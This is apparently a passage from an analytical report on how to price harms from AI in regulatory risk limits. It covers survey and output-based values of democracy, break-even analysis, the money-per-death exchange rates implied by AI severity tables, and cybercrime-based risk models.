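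Checking a risk against a limit on expected harm also requires its probability. The Swiss office considers probability estimates for deliberate attacks too unreliable, because attackers change their plans and there are few past cases. Experts instead give each attack a plausibility score from 1 to 5, based on the attackers' intent and ability and on how feasible the attack is. The office plots these attacks on a separate diagram and warns that plausibility scores can't be compared with the frequencies of other hazards. Multiplying an attack's harm in francs by its plausibility score would not give expected harm, so an AI-assisted biological attack couldn't be checked against such a limit even if its harm were totaled in francs.

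Britain estimates the percentage likelihood of deliberate attacks and plots them alongside other risks, but it assesses attacks over two years and other risks over five. A 10% chance of an attack in two years gets the same likelihood score as a 10% chance of a flood in five years, even though the first is about 5% a year and the second about 2%. A regulator would have to convert both to yearly probabilities before comparing their expected harm.

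## Can damage to democracy and public trust be given a price?

The Swiss price for lost public confidence isn't based on asking people what they would give up to keep that confidence. Economists have looked for better evidence by asking people to choose between elections and income, estimating how much output a country loses when its democracy collapses, and comparing how satisfied people are with their lives under different institutions.

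### Trading elections for income

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed at random in six ways: the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health cover, whether effort or connections mattered more for success, and whether people chose the government in free elections.

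The researchers assigned these features at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed the ratings. They calculated the price of free elections by dividing the effect of free elections by the effect of extra income. In Brazil, free elections raised a society's rating 1.68 times as much as extra income equal to the national average, so the average Brazilian would need a raise of 168% of average income to accept a country without free elections. The figure was 219% in the United States and 236% in France (95% interval about 125% to 350%).

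These prices extrapolate well beyond the incomes respondents were offered, which ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average. A price of 219% therefore assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the last. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports a later survey that offered incomes up to 2.8 times the average. It found that this assumption fails, because a rise from 2 to 2.5 times the average hardly changed the ratings. The median American's price in that survey was 119%, roughly half the earlier figure. The lower price doesn't necessarily mean that Americans came to care less about elections, since the two surveys calculate the price somewhat differently and the later one also asked about safety from crime.

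Respondents also compared only the two extremes, free elections and no elections. An AI system is more likely to do partial damage, for example by spreading forged recordings of a candidate in the last week of a campaign. Adserà and colleagues point out that voters in other experiments were fairly tolerant of small violations of democratic rules. Assigning 1% of the price to 1% of the damage would therefore be a guess.

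An average also hides disagreement. When two societies differed only in whether they held free elections, about a quarter of respondents were predicted to prefer the one without them. Most of this minority opposed elections only weakly. For a majority to prefer the society without elections, it would have to offer an income rise of about 400% in Brazil and France, and 500% in the United States. In France, though, a slim majority would give up elections without any income rise if the alternative provided public health care and rewarded effort while the democracy did neither.

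### The cost in lost output

A democracy may also make a country richer, in which case its collapse has a cost that economists can look for in national accounts. The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, who studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. A plain before-and-after comparison would mislead, because countries tend to become democracies just after a recession and would probably have recovered anyway. The researchers therefore compared countries with similar output in the previous four years:

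output this year = β × democracy + γ₁ × output last year + … + γ₄ × output four years ago + country effect + year effect

Output is the logarithm of GDP per person, so β is roughly a percentage change. Becoming a democracy adds about 0.79% to GDP per person in the first year. The four γ values sum to 0.963, so most of any gain carries over into later years, and new gains build on it. The long-run effect is β ÷ (1 − sum of γ), or 0.79 ÷ 0.037, about 21%. Two other methods gave similar answers, including one that used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries.

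That division makes the result sensitive to small changes in the estimates. When Acemoglu and colleagues let each country have its own growth trend, the first-year effect rose slightly, to 0.91%, but the share that carries over fell to 0.85. The long-run gain is then 0.91 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6%. The researchers report this lower figure in a footnote and prefer the larger one.

Setting a limit on AI harm requires an estimate of the cost of losing democracy, which may differ from the gain from acquiring it. Acemoglu and colleagues found that collapses of democracy reduce output, though they could estimate this effect less precisely than the gain. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, studied collapses directly, using data on 169 countries from 1999 to 2023. They compared countries whose democracy broke down with countries that stayed democratic, and accounted for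 the possibility that the two groups were already on different paths. Income per person fell by 1% to 2% on average, and by 4% to 6% after two decades. When they examined the parts of democracy separately, only the loss of free and fair elections had a consistent effect, unlike weaker courts and less freedom of expression.

Many of their individual estimates can't be distinguished from zero. For example, one of their main measures of breakdown gives a loss of 1.0%, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 2.6% to a gain of 0.5%. Some of the loss may also come from how other countries react. A paper quoted in an online post, *Democracy and human rights are only associated with higher welfare holding income*, argues that rich democracies and international organisations treat other democracies better. If so, the cost of a collapse depends partly on whether other governments notice it and respond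 with sanctions.

### What a collapse would cost Brazil

Brazil stayed democratic throughout the period, and its income per person peaked at $9,216 in 2015 prices. For its population of about 210 million, the estimates give the following annual losses. The two figures from Acemoglu and colleagues rest on the assumption that a collapse exactly undoes the gain from democracy.

| Estimate | Income lost | Loss per person | Loss for Brazil |
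|---|---|---|---|
| Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, average after a collapse | 1.5% | $138 | $29 billion |
| Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, after two decades | 4% to 6% | $369 to $553 | $77 billion to $116 billion |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, with country trends | 5.7% | $530 | $111 billion |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, main estimate | 16.7% | $1,536 | $323 billion |

The smallest loss, $29 billion a year, is equivalent to about 20,000 deaths a year if the value of a statistical life is 156 times income per person, the ratio behind the World Health Organization estimates.

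In the survey, the cost of a year without elections was equivalent to 1.68 years' income for each Brazilian, or about 1/93 of a statistical life. For 210 million people, that is equivalent to 2.3 million deaths a year, more than 100 times the figure based on output. Part of the gap arises because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it. The two methods also measure different things. The survey held income constant, so its price covers what people value about elections apart from prosperity, while the output figure covers only prosperity. In principle, an analyst could therefore add the two figures.

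Output leaves out a great deal:

- the value of having a vote, and of being able to remove a government
- imprisonment, torture and killing by the new regime, except where they reduce output
- who bears the loss, since a fall of 1.5% could mean hunger for some people and nothing for others
- damage that stops short of a collapse, such as one stolen mayoral election
- lost trust that never shows up in spending or investment

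A limit based on output alone would also count a takeover as a benefit if the dictatorship's economy grew faster than that of the democracy it replaced.

### Life satisfaction as a price

The remaining method uses life satisfaction scores, as the WELLBY does. An analyst estimates how much satisfaction falls when trust or political rights decline, and how much extra income would make up for it. Suppose doubling a person's income raises satisfaction by 0.2 points and a loss of trust in government lowers it by 0.05. The person's income would then have to rise by 19% to make up for the loss (a quarter of a doubling, or 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). If the loss of trust lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points instead, the required increase is 41%. If doubling income also adds only 0.1 points, the required increase is 100%.

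Small errors in either estimate therefore change the price greatly, and both are hard to get right. Happy people may trust their government because they are happy, and places with more democracy also differ in language, religion and wealth.

Switzerland illustrates the difficulty of pricing democracy because its cantons give citizens different powers to call referendums. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored these powers from 1 to 6 and compared them with the life satisfaction of about 6,000 residents. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who gave the top satisfaction score. The rise was smaller among foreigners, who can't vote in these referendums, which suggests that taking part matters in itself. But *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction in Switzerland* (Dorn et al., 2008) found no robust link in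 a different survey. If the sign of the effect is uncertain even in a country with such good data, a price based on it is too unreliable to use in a risk limit.

### How large would the benefit have to be?

US agencies often face benefits they can't price. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, describes how they can use break-even analysis, which asks how high the unpriced benefits would have to be to justify the costs. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of Sunstein's examples, in which a project has benefits of $60 million and measurable costs of $55 million. Any unpriced damage would have to be worth more than $5 million to change the decision. Officials may find it much easier to judge whether the damage exceeds $5 million than to say what it is worth.

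The US Justice Department used this method for its 2012 rule on preventing rape in prisons, *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape*. It put the cost of full compliance at about $470 million a year. According to the congressional auditor, GAO, the department calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented the sexual abuse of about 1,671 people a year, which works out at roughly $280,000 per victim. The department estimated that more than 200,000 people were victims in 2008, so preventing less than 1% of cases would be enough.

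The department put a money value on rape, which many people would find offensive, but it didn't need to price everything that makes rape in custody wrong. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein separates benefits that agencies can't measure because they lack information from those, such as human dignity and fairness, that seem impossible to measure. The part of the harm that the department priced was enough to justify the prison rule's cost, so any value placed on dignity only strengthened the case.

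The same approach can work for democracy. Suppose a safeguard against AI-run election fraud costs $100 million a year and cuts Brazil's yearly chance of a democratic collapse by 1 in 10,000. It breaks even if a collapse does $1 trillion of harm. Countries in the study by Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt spent about 12 years under autocracy after a collapse, so at $29 billion a year, the lost output comes to about $350 billion without discounting. Harms not counted in output would have to make up the other $650 billion. That is about $260 a year, or 2.8% of income, for each of 210 million people over 12 years.

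Brazilians in the survey wanted 168%. Even if the survey overstated the true value by a factor of 50, the safeguard would be worth its cost. An official can therefore approve it without settling on a price for democracy.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the safeguard reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000. Without evidence for that reduction, the break-even figure is falsely reassuring. Sunstein says the method is most useful when an agency can put upper or lower bounds on the benefit, but the output estimate doesn't provide a firm lower bound here because its range includes zero. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method but warns that it could divert effort from measuring benefits that agencies could learn to measure.

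Like Jones's spending model, break-even analysis can show that a safeguard is worth buying, but not that the risk left over is acceptable.

### Do institutions shape the price people put on them?

People learn what to value partly from the institutions they live under, so pricing those institutions by people's preferences can be circular. For example, if a government abolished elections, people who grew up without them might not miss them, and the government could then cite a survey in which they placed little value on elections.

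The 2026 survey gives this objection some support. The median price of free elections was 27% of average income in urban China, 41% in Singapore, 46% in urban India, 90% in Mexico and 170% in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for more than half of the variation that the researchers could explain, compared with under a third for income and safety. A limit based on local prices would allow an AI company to do six times as much damage to elections in China as in Argentina, relative to income.

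But the survey doesn't show that institutions cause these differences, and Adsera and colleagues say their study can't identify where the differences come from. India has held competitive elections for most of its history, yet its median price is closer to China's than to Mexico's. Some Chinese respondents may also have been wary of praising elections in an online survey, even though the design hides their opinion of elections among several other features.

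Defenders of pricing can reply that every price has this problem to some degree. The value of a statistical life, for example, depends on income, which also depends on institutions. A regulator can deal with the unfairness between countries by using a single value everywhere, as the OECD accepts for some cross-border policies.

The circularity remains for AI even with a single value, because a system that persuades people at scale could change the price. If a chatbot convinced millions of users that elections were pointless, those users would put a lower price on damage to democracy in a new survey, and the measured harm would shrink even though the real harm had grown. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting the price before a system is released and not lowering it in response to later surveys.

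### Who has the authority to set the price?

A related objection concerns who may choose an exchange rate. When a transport department decides that preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, voters who disagree can elect a government that changes the figure, and that power is part of what makes the figure legitimate. If officials use a similar figure to justify giving up elections in exchange for other benefits, voters can no longer change the figure.

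This is a strong argument against pricing the end of elections, but a much weaker one against pricing small, reversible damage. Governments already decide how many polling stations to open and how much to spend on protecting voter rolls, and each of those budgets implies that some extra security isn't worth its cost. A regulator could price damage that the next election can put right, and decide separately how much risk of losing elections altogether is acceptable.

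The survey price is also weak here because it measures what each person would accept to live without elections, and one person can't consent to the loss of another person's vote. If 90% of citizens would give up elections for a raise, the other 10% would still lose their right to vote without having agreed to it.

### Trades that people refuse

Some people object to even asking whether such damage can be priced. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money. They also thought less of an administrator who chose the boy after long thought than of one who chose him at once. When the choice was between two children, they admired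 long thought. Tetlock and colleagues call exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and they found that even considering one can make a person look immoral.

If elections are sacred in this sense, people asked directly for a price will protest, refuse or give absurdly large numbers. The surveys by Adserà and colleagues avoid this by making respondents choose between whole societies, but a forced choice can hide a refusal to trade elections for income. Someone who always picks the society with elections, whatever the income, has no finite price but is averaged in as if they had a high one. In the 2026 survey, estimates of individual prices became unstable for people whose choices barely responded to income, so the researchers dropped the top and bottom 1% in each country.

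Most respondents seemed willing to make hypothetical trades. In Argentina, where elections mattered most, respondents still chose about 30% of the societies that had no elections and offered less than 89% of average income. This is evidence against the idea that most people regard elections as beyond price, though respondents gave up nothing by picking an imaginary society. Outrage at the question is also poor evidence of how much harm a loss would do. It may instead show that people don't trust officials who put prices on such things, which is a reason for regulators to explain their reasoning openly.

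### Measuring AI's share of the damage

Even with an agreed price, analysts would need to estimate how much damage AI had caused, which is hard because democracies usually erode slowly and for many reasons. By one count, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt find 22 democratic breakdowns in the decade to 2013 and 24 in the decade to 2023. Chatbots that could hold a convincing conversation arrived only at the end of the second decade. If breakdowns now became more common, analysts would have to separate AI's effect from the effects of economic trouble, polarisation and ambitious leaders.

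Experiments can isolate one part of the effect, such as how far a chatbot shifts voters' support for a candidate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A limit could cap the number of points that a model shifts voters in a standard test.

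Persuasion isn't harmful in itself, since campaigns exist to persuade, so a cap would have to apply to persuasion that relies on lies or hides who is behind it. The effect on an election also depends on reach. If a model shifted support by 4 points among the 2% of voters who talked with it, the average shift across all voters would be 0.08 points, which is too small to matter except in a very close race.

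Democracy indices measure the damage more directly. The Varieties of Democracy project, a research group that scores countries' institutions, publishes an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. A regulator could limit the probability that an AI system pushes a country below a chosen score. The estimated effect on income depends heavily on that score. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt tried five cut-offs between 0.385 and 0.526. In their main calculation, falling below 0.455 was associated with a 1.6% loss of income, while falling below 0.385 was associated with a 0.1% gain, indistinguishable from zero.

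An index also records damage only after it has happened and doesn't show what caused it. A developer deciding whether to release a model can run a persuasion test beforehand, but would still have to estimate how much a given shift in voters' opinions would lower a country's score.

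## What exchange rates are built into AI severity tables?

Most people who assess AI risk never state a dollar value for an election or a life, but the severity tables they use imply one. Two recent tables cover both deaths and dollars. At the thresholds where their severity levels begin, the implied dollar value per death differs between the two by a factor of 10 for small disasters and about 100 for the largest.

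### A six-level table built on deaths

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The workbook adapts the method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how a chain of failures could damage a reactor core. Assessors describe how an AI system could cause harm, estimate the size of each kind of harm and convert the estimates into one of six severity levels.

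The researchers started with deaths. They set the upper end of each level by multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two:

upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

The eighth Fibonacci number, F(8), is 21, so level 1 ends at 21 deaths, rounded to 20. Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700. Multiplying by 55, 89 and 144 in turn puts the ends of levels 3, 4 and 5 at about 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. The next product would be 117 billion, many times the world's population, so level 6 has no real upper end.

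Wisakanto and colleagues chose steps that grow because harm from AI can cascade through society, and chose the starting point to give a practical scale. Neither reason is specific to Fibonacci numbers. The formula sets only the death thresholds. The researchers set the exchange rates afterwards, when they translated deaths into other harms.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Social disruption | Dollars per death | Jobless per death |
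|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ | Large protests that disrupt the economy | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ | Riots in several cities | $10 million | 300 |
| 3 | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ | Widespread rioting, martial law | $10 million | 286 |
| 4 | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ | Severe destabilisation of several states | $1 million | 300 |
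| 5 | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ | Breakdown of order in dozens of countries | $10 million | 0.004 |
| 6 | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most people can't earn enough to live | Collapse of civilisation | $0.8 million | – |

At most levels, one death equals $10 million of damage or 300 people out of work for at least a year. Two figures don't fit these rates and look like misprints, though both remain in the current version of the paper. Level 4 starts at $40 billion, but at $10 million per death it would start at $400 billion. Its jobs figure of 12 million is still 300 per death, which suggests the dollar figure is wrong. Level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work, which can't be right because level 3 already starts at 200,000. At 300 per death, level 5 would start at about 1 billion.

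Under the printed figures, a $100 billion loss falls in level 4, alongside events that kill at least 40,000 people, when it should be in level 3. A system that put 15,000 people out of work for a year would count as "extreme", as would a war that killed 3.5 million. The workbook is an early version still in user testing, so there is time to correct the figures.

The low rate at level 6 may be deliberate. At $10 million per death, the level would start at $5 quadrillion, about 45 years of world output, which is too large a loss to be possible. The lower rate keeps the money column usable, but it gives a dollar about 12 times as much weight relative to a death as it has at level 5.

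The usual $10 million is close to US values of a statistical life and almost four times the OECD's world average. Dividing it by 300 gives about $33,000 for each person out of work, roughly 40% of yearly US output per person. That seems low if it is meant to cover distress as well as lost income. But the earlier example based on life satisfaction implies a similar rate, with 360 to 500 job losses equal to the death of one 20-year-old.

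These rates apply only at the lower bound of each level. With the corrected figure, level 3 covers 700 to 40,000 deaths and $7 billion to $400 billion in losses. It therefore groups a $7 billion loss with an attack that kills 39,000 people, which implies about $180,000 per death, and a $390 billion loss with an attack that kills 700, which implies about $560 million per death. The Swiss severity classes are much narrower, so their rates vary far less within a class.

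The columns without numbers also imply exchange rates. Large protests that disrupt the economy share a severity level with a single death, and riots in several cities share one with 20 deaths. Swiss officials give far more weight to this kind of harm, treating a loss of public confidence that brings large demonstrations as equal to about 170 deaths. The examples also involve political judgements. Wisakanto and colleagues list Brexit at level 4 with the Iraq War, although many British voters would deny that Brexit was a harm.

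The table has no column for harm to democracy. An assessor could enter a rigged election as social disruption if people rioted, but undetected election fraud has no obvious place. A companion list of examples partly fills the gap by rating "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" at level 5, the same level as 3.5 million deaths.

### The ten-column table behind the 2026 expert survey

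Saeri and colleagues used a different table for their Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's anonymous ratings and reasons. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new AI safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

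The five severity levels cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, loss of privacy and violations of human rights. Saeri and colleagues adapted the levels from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and from severity scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores past incidents on a closely related scale, also with five levels and ten kinds of harm. These are the survey's levels for three of the ten kinds of harm.

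| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Dollars per death where the level begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | – |
| 2 Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | – |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | $1 million |
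| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | $1 million |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | $100,000 |

The catastrophic level of the six-level table equates $100 billion with a million deaths. That is $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the table's usual rate of $10 million. At the usual rate, $100 billion equals only 10,000 deaths, so a financial loss can count as catastrophic when it is a hundred times less severe than the death threshold for the same level. The financial threshold would have to be $10 trillion to match a million deaths at that rate.

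Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold even lower, at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. They raised it after six experts tested the survey, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss now falls between severe and catastrophic.

The severe level covers such a wide range of harm that it hardly sets an exchange rate. It includes both a $100 million fraud and an attack that kills almost a million people, and treating those as equal would value each death at about $100.

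The rates for privacy are easier to read. A breach of identifiable data moves from minor to substantial when it affects 1,000 people, and the table sets the same threshold at one death or $1 million. It becomes severe at a million people, which the table equates with 100 deaths or $100 million. The implied price of a breach therefore falls from $1,000 per person to $100, and the number of people whose breached data counts as much as one death rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

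Damage to democracy gets much less weight than other evidence suggests it should. Election interference is rated the same as losses of $10,000 to $1 million, less than many campaigns spend on advertising. Systematic voter suppression is rated the same as 1 to 99 deaths, while the Dutch method would rate a law that took the vote from opposition supporters the same as 100 to 1,000 deaths. An authoritarian takeover is rated severe, the same as losses of up to $10 billion, but even the smallest estimate of Brazil's lost output after a collapse of democracy was $29 billion a year.

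### How the table could drive the headline

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. MIT opens its public summary with the first result and defines "catastrophic" only further down, so a hurried reader may well picture a million deaths, although the experts were answering a broader question.

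MIT FutureTech, which led the study, published the exact wording along with the table. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest severity level. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one of ten columns. If each column independently had a 2% chance of reaching that level, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The true effect is smaller because real catastrophes overlap. An event that kills a million people, for example, will also cost more than $100 billion. If all ten always happened together, the figure would stay at 2%.

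Under this rule, the column with the lowest threshold has the most influence, and for many risks that is probably money. The question covers harm "over the next 5 years" but doesn't specify whether to count the worst single event or the total. The choice makes a large difference for harms that build up slowly. One expert wrote that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the five-year total would be $100 billion, which is the catastrophic threshold.

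Cybercrime shows the same problem. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of global damage that comes to about $2.5 trillion over five years. If AI caused 4% of that, the total would reach $100 billion even if nobody died and no attack made the news. The cost of five years of US data centre pollution could also reach $100 billion at the rate Han and colleagues project for 2028. This may help explain why the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations, the same as weapons and cyberattacks.

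The infrastructure column also has a low bar for catastrophe, with several countries losing power as its example. The 2003 blackout came close to that description, since it hit parts of two countries, but its cost of $6 billion to $10 billion would make it only severe.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across columns. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes permanent, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If so, and if a death is valued at $10 million, the harms in the top level differ by a factor of 10,000, from a $100 billion loss to lock-in. Lock-in would count as catastrophic at either value, so this mismatch doesn't inflate the headline percentages. Raising the financial threshold to $10 trillion, however, could lower them, perhaps by a lot.

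Some of the 18 risks also overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so two risks can pass 10% because of the same imagined event. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to add the percentages together, and describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold. They say small changes to the table could move individual risks above or below 10%.

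They are less careful when they say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Their two sources for this are US dam safety guidelines, where the main concern is how many people a flood would kill. A limit on deaths can't show that a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is intolerable, particularly if the loss is spread over five years and millions of victims.

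Comparisons with other forecasts don't show how much the table matters. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That question implies a rate of $200 million per death, 2,000 times the rate in their own table. In forecasting tournaments on far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the difference may come from who made the estimates, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

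This doesn't mean the experts were wrong. Some may have had mass deaths in mind throughout, especially for weapons, which they gave a 21% chance of catastrophe. The published percentages don't show which column each expert had in mind. A future survey could ask for a separate probability in each column, at least for deaths and money, so readers could apply their own exchange rate.

### Leaving the rates open

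In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favour grading harms by severity but decline to recommend a standard scale. They advise companies and governments to model how severe each kind of harm could be, estimate how likely each level of severity is, and decide which combinations are intolerable, leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty. Their definition of intolerable risk covers inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes to society's values, and severe harm to public safety and human rights.

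An early draft from November 2024 covered only dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After workshops with outside experts, Raman and colleagues added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses from automation. The wider scope makes the missing exchange rates more important. Two companies could both follow the advice and still disagree by a factor of 100 about what financial loss is as bad as a thousand deaths. Raman and colleagues sensibly want people from many fields to settle such questions together, but those people would still need to choose a rate.

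In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to avoid exchange rates by using only rankings. They argue that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another but not by how much. They tested this idea on 816 expert annotations of AI incidents from a public database, each recording the type of harm and the group it affected. They ranked harm to nine groups from least to most severe, with artists at 1, workers at 5 and the general public at 9. They present this order as an illustration that users can replace.

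Their score for each type of harm is the area under a curve, which simplifies to

score = (average rank of the people harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, which means an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harm scored 0.73 and financial harm 0.51. Because the ranks reflect who is harmed and not how badly, an AI system that killed only artists would score 0.06, while one that mildly annoyed the general public would score 0.94.

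The score also has the same flaw as a mean severity class, because averaging ranks treats the steps between them as equal. Harm that always affects workers scores 0.5, and so does harm split evenly between artists and the general public, no matter how much worse harm to the general public may be.

Vei and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the order of the groups. Swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms, and the highest and lowest types stayed the same even when they deleted 80% of the annotations. Larger disagreements about the order matter much more. Across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm runs from 0.13 to 0.86. Financial harm never scores below 0.35, so it is well above political and economic harm in at least one order.

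They suggest that users could also apply the method to MIT's incident ratings, which grade the harm itself. That would fix the problem with the artists but not the one with equal steps. It also wouldn't help a regulator set a limit on total harm, because the score depends only on how incidents are distributed across ranks. If the number of incidents at every rank doubled, the score wouldn't change.

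## Which units do AI risk models and company thresholds use?

Most researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk avoid exchange rates by choosing a separate unit for each kind of risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a harmful chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm if it does. Only the last factor needs a unit of harm, which they choose based on the risk domain. For cyberattacks, they use economic damage in US dollars. This produces claims such as "if a model scores above this level on a test, expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit in dollars.

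The method's developers also want it to work for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but so far they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it covers more diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

Murray and colleagues say that quantifying AI risks helps people compare them with each other. This is true within cybersecurity, where a companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimates yearly economic damage for nine kinds of attack, so a reader can rank them. Ranking any of them against a biological risk measured in deaths would require an exchange rate between money and deaths, which neither paper provides.

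Harm can also be hard to estimate in a familiar unit. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one kind of attack, they disagreed far more about quantities, including the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The companion paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

### What the cybercrime baseline counts

To work out how much harm AI adds, modellers need to know how much cybercrime already costs. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates $500 billion a year. It reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and builds its own from three parts: about $200 billion in losses to individuals, about $200 billion that businesses lose or spend on attacks and their aftermath, and about $100 billion in security spending. The paper extrapolates the first two figures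 to the whole world from a US survey of individuals and a UK government survey of businesses.

The total leaves out deaths, lost business and lost trust in online services, which Lukosiute and colleagues class as indirect costs. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the total includes the ransom and the repair bill but not the deaths of patients. This may matter little for the world total, because it would take about 3,500 deaths a year to raise it by a tenth at the US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. But deaths could be most of the harm from an attack on hospitals or a power grid.

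Counting security spending as harm causes a different problem. Suppose a developer warns that its new model is good at hacking, and firms respond by spending an extra $20 billion on protection. If that keeps thefts at their old level, measured harm still rises by $20 billion. The spending is a real cost, but including it in a harm limit could penalize the developer for giving the warning.

Small percentage changes in this baseline amount to large sums. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, a 2% rise $10 billion and a 0.2% rise $1 billion. They also say the data are too poor to detect such increases directly. The top of their 90% interval is ten times the bottom, so a regulator could not check a limit of $1 billion in extra damage by comparing annual totals and would have to rely on a model of what AI contributes.

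### Dollars, casualties and the speed of research

Anterola and colleagues use a different unit in each of their three domains. For cyber risk, they estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it through a public interface. They chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. The estimate rises with the baseline, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the baseline's 90% interval. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders.

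Within the domain, the shared unit lets Anterola and colleagues compare ways of releasing the same model. The figure is about $136 billion a year if anyone can download it and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it. They guessed at these differences without measurements, but an auditor could replace the guesses with data and keep the dollar scale.

They compare their results with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models. The law's figure is for property damage from a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total across millions of crimes. They acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

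The $67.9 billion is 68 times the reference figure, but 73% of it comes from common crimes that cost an average of $10,000 to $550,000 each. Only two of their ten categories of attack have average damage above $1 billion. In those two, their assumptions imply that AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. A regulator who limits the yearly total would therefore find the public release far over the limit, while one who counts only billion-dollar incidents would find almost no added risk.

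The yearly total is the better guide to expected harm, since a thousand thefts of $1 million cost as much as one theft of $1 billion. The estimate for rare attacks is also less reliable. It depends on the assumption that AI gives very little help to the most skilled attackers, and the same inputs imply about seven attacks a year costing $3 billion or more even without AI. That rate looks too high, since about one of those attacks would cost $10 billion, which is Lukosiute and colleagues' high estimate for WannaCry, the computer worm that spread around the world in 2017.

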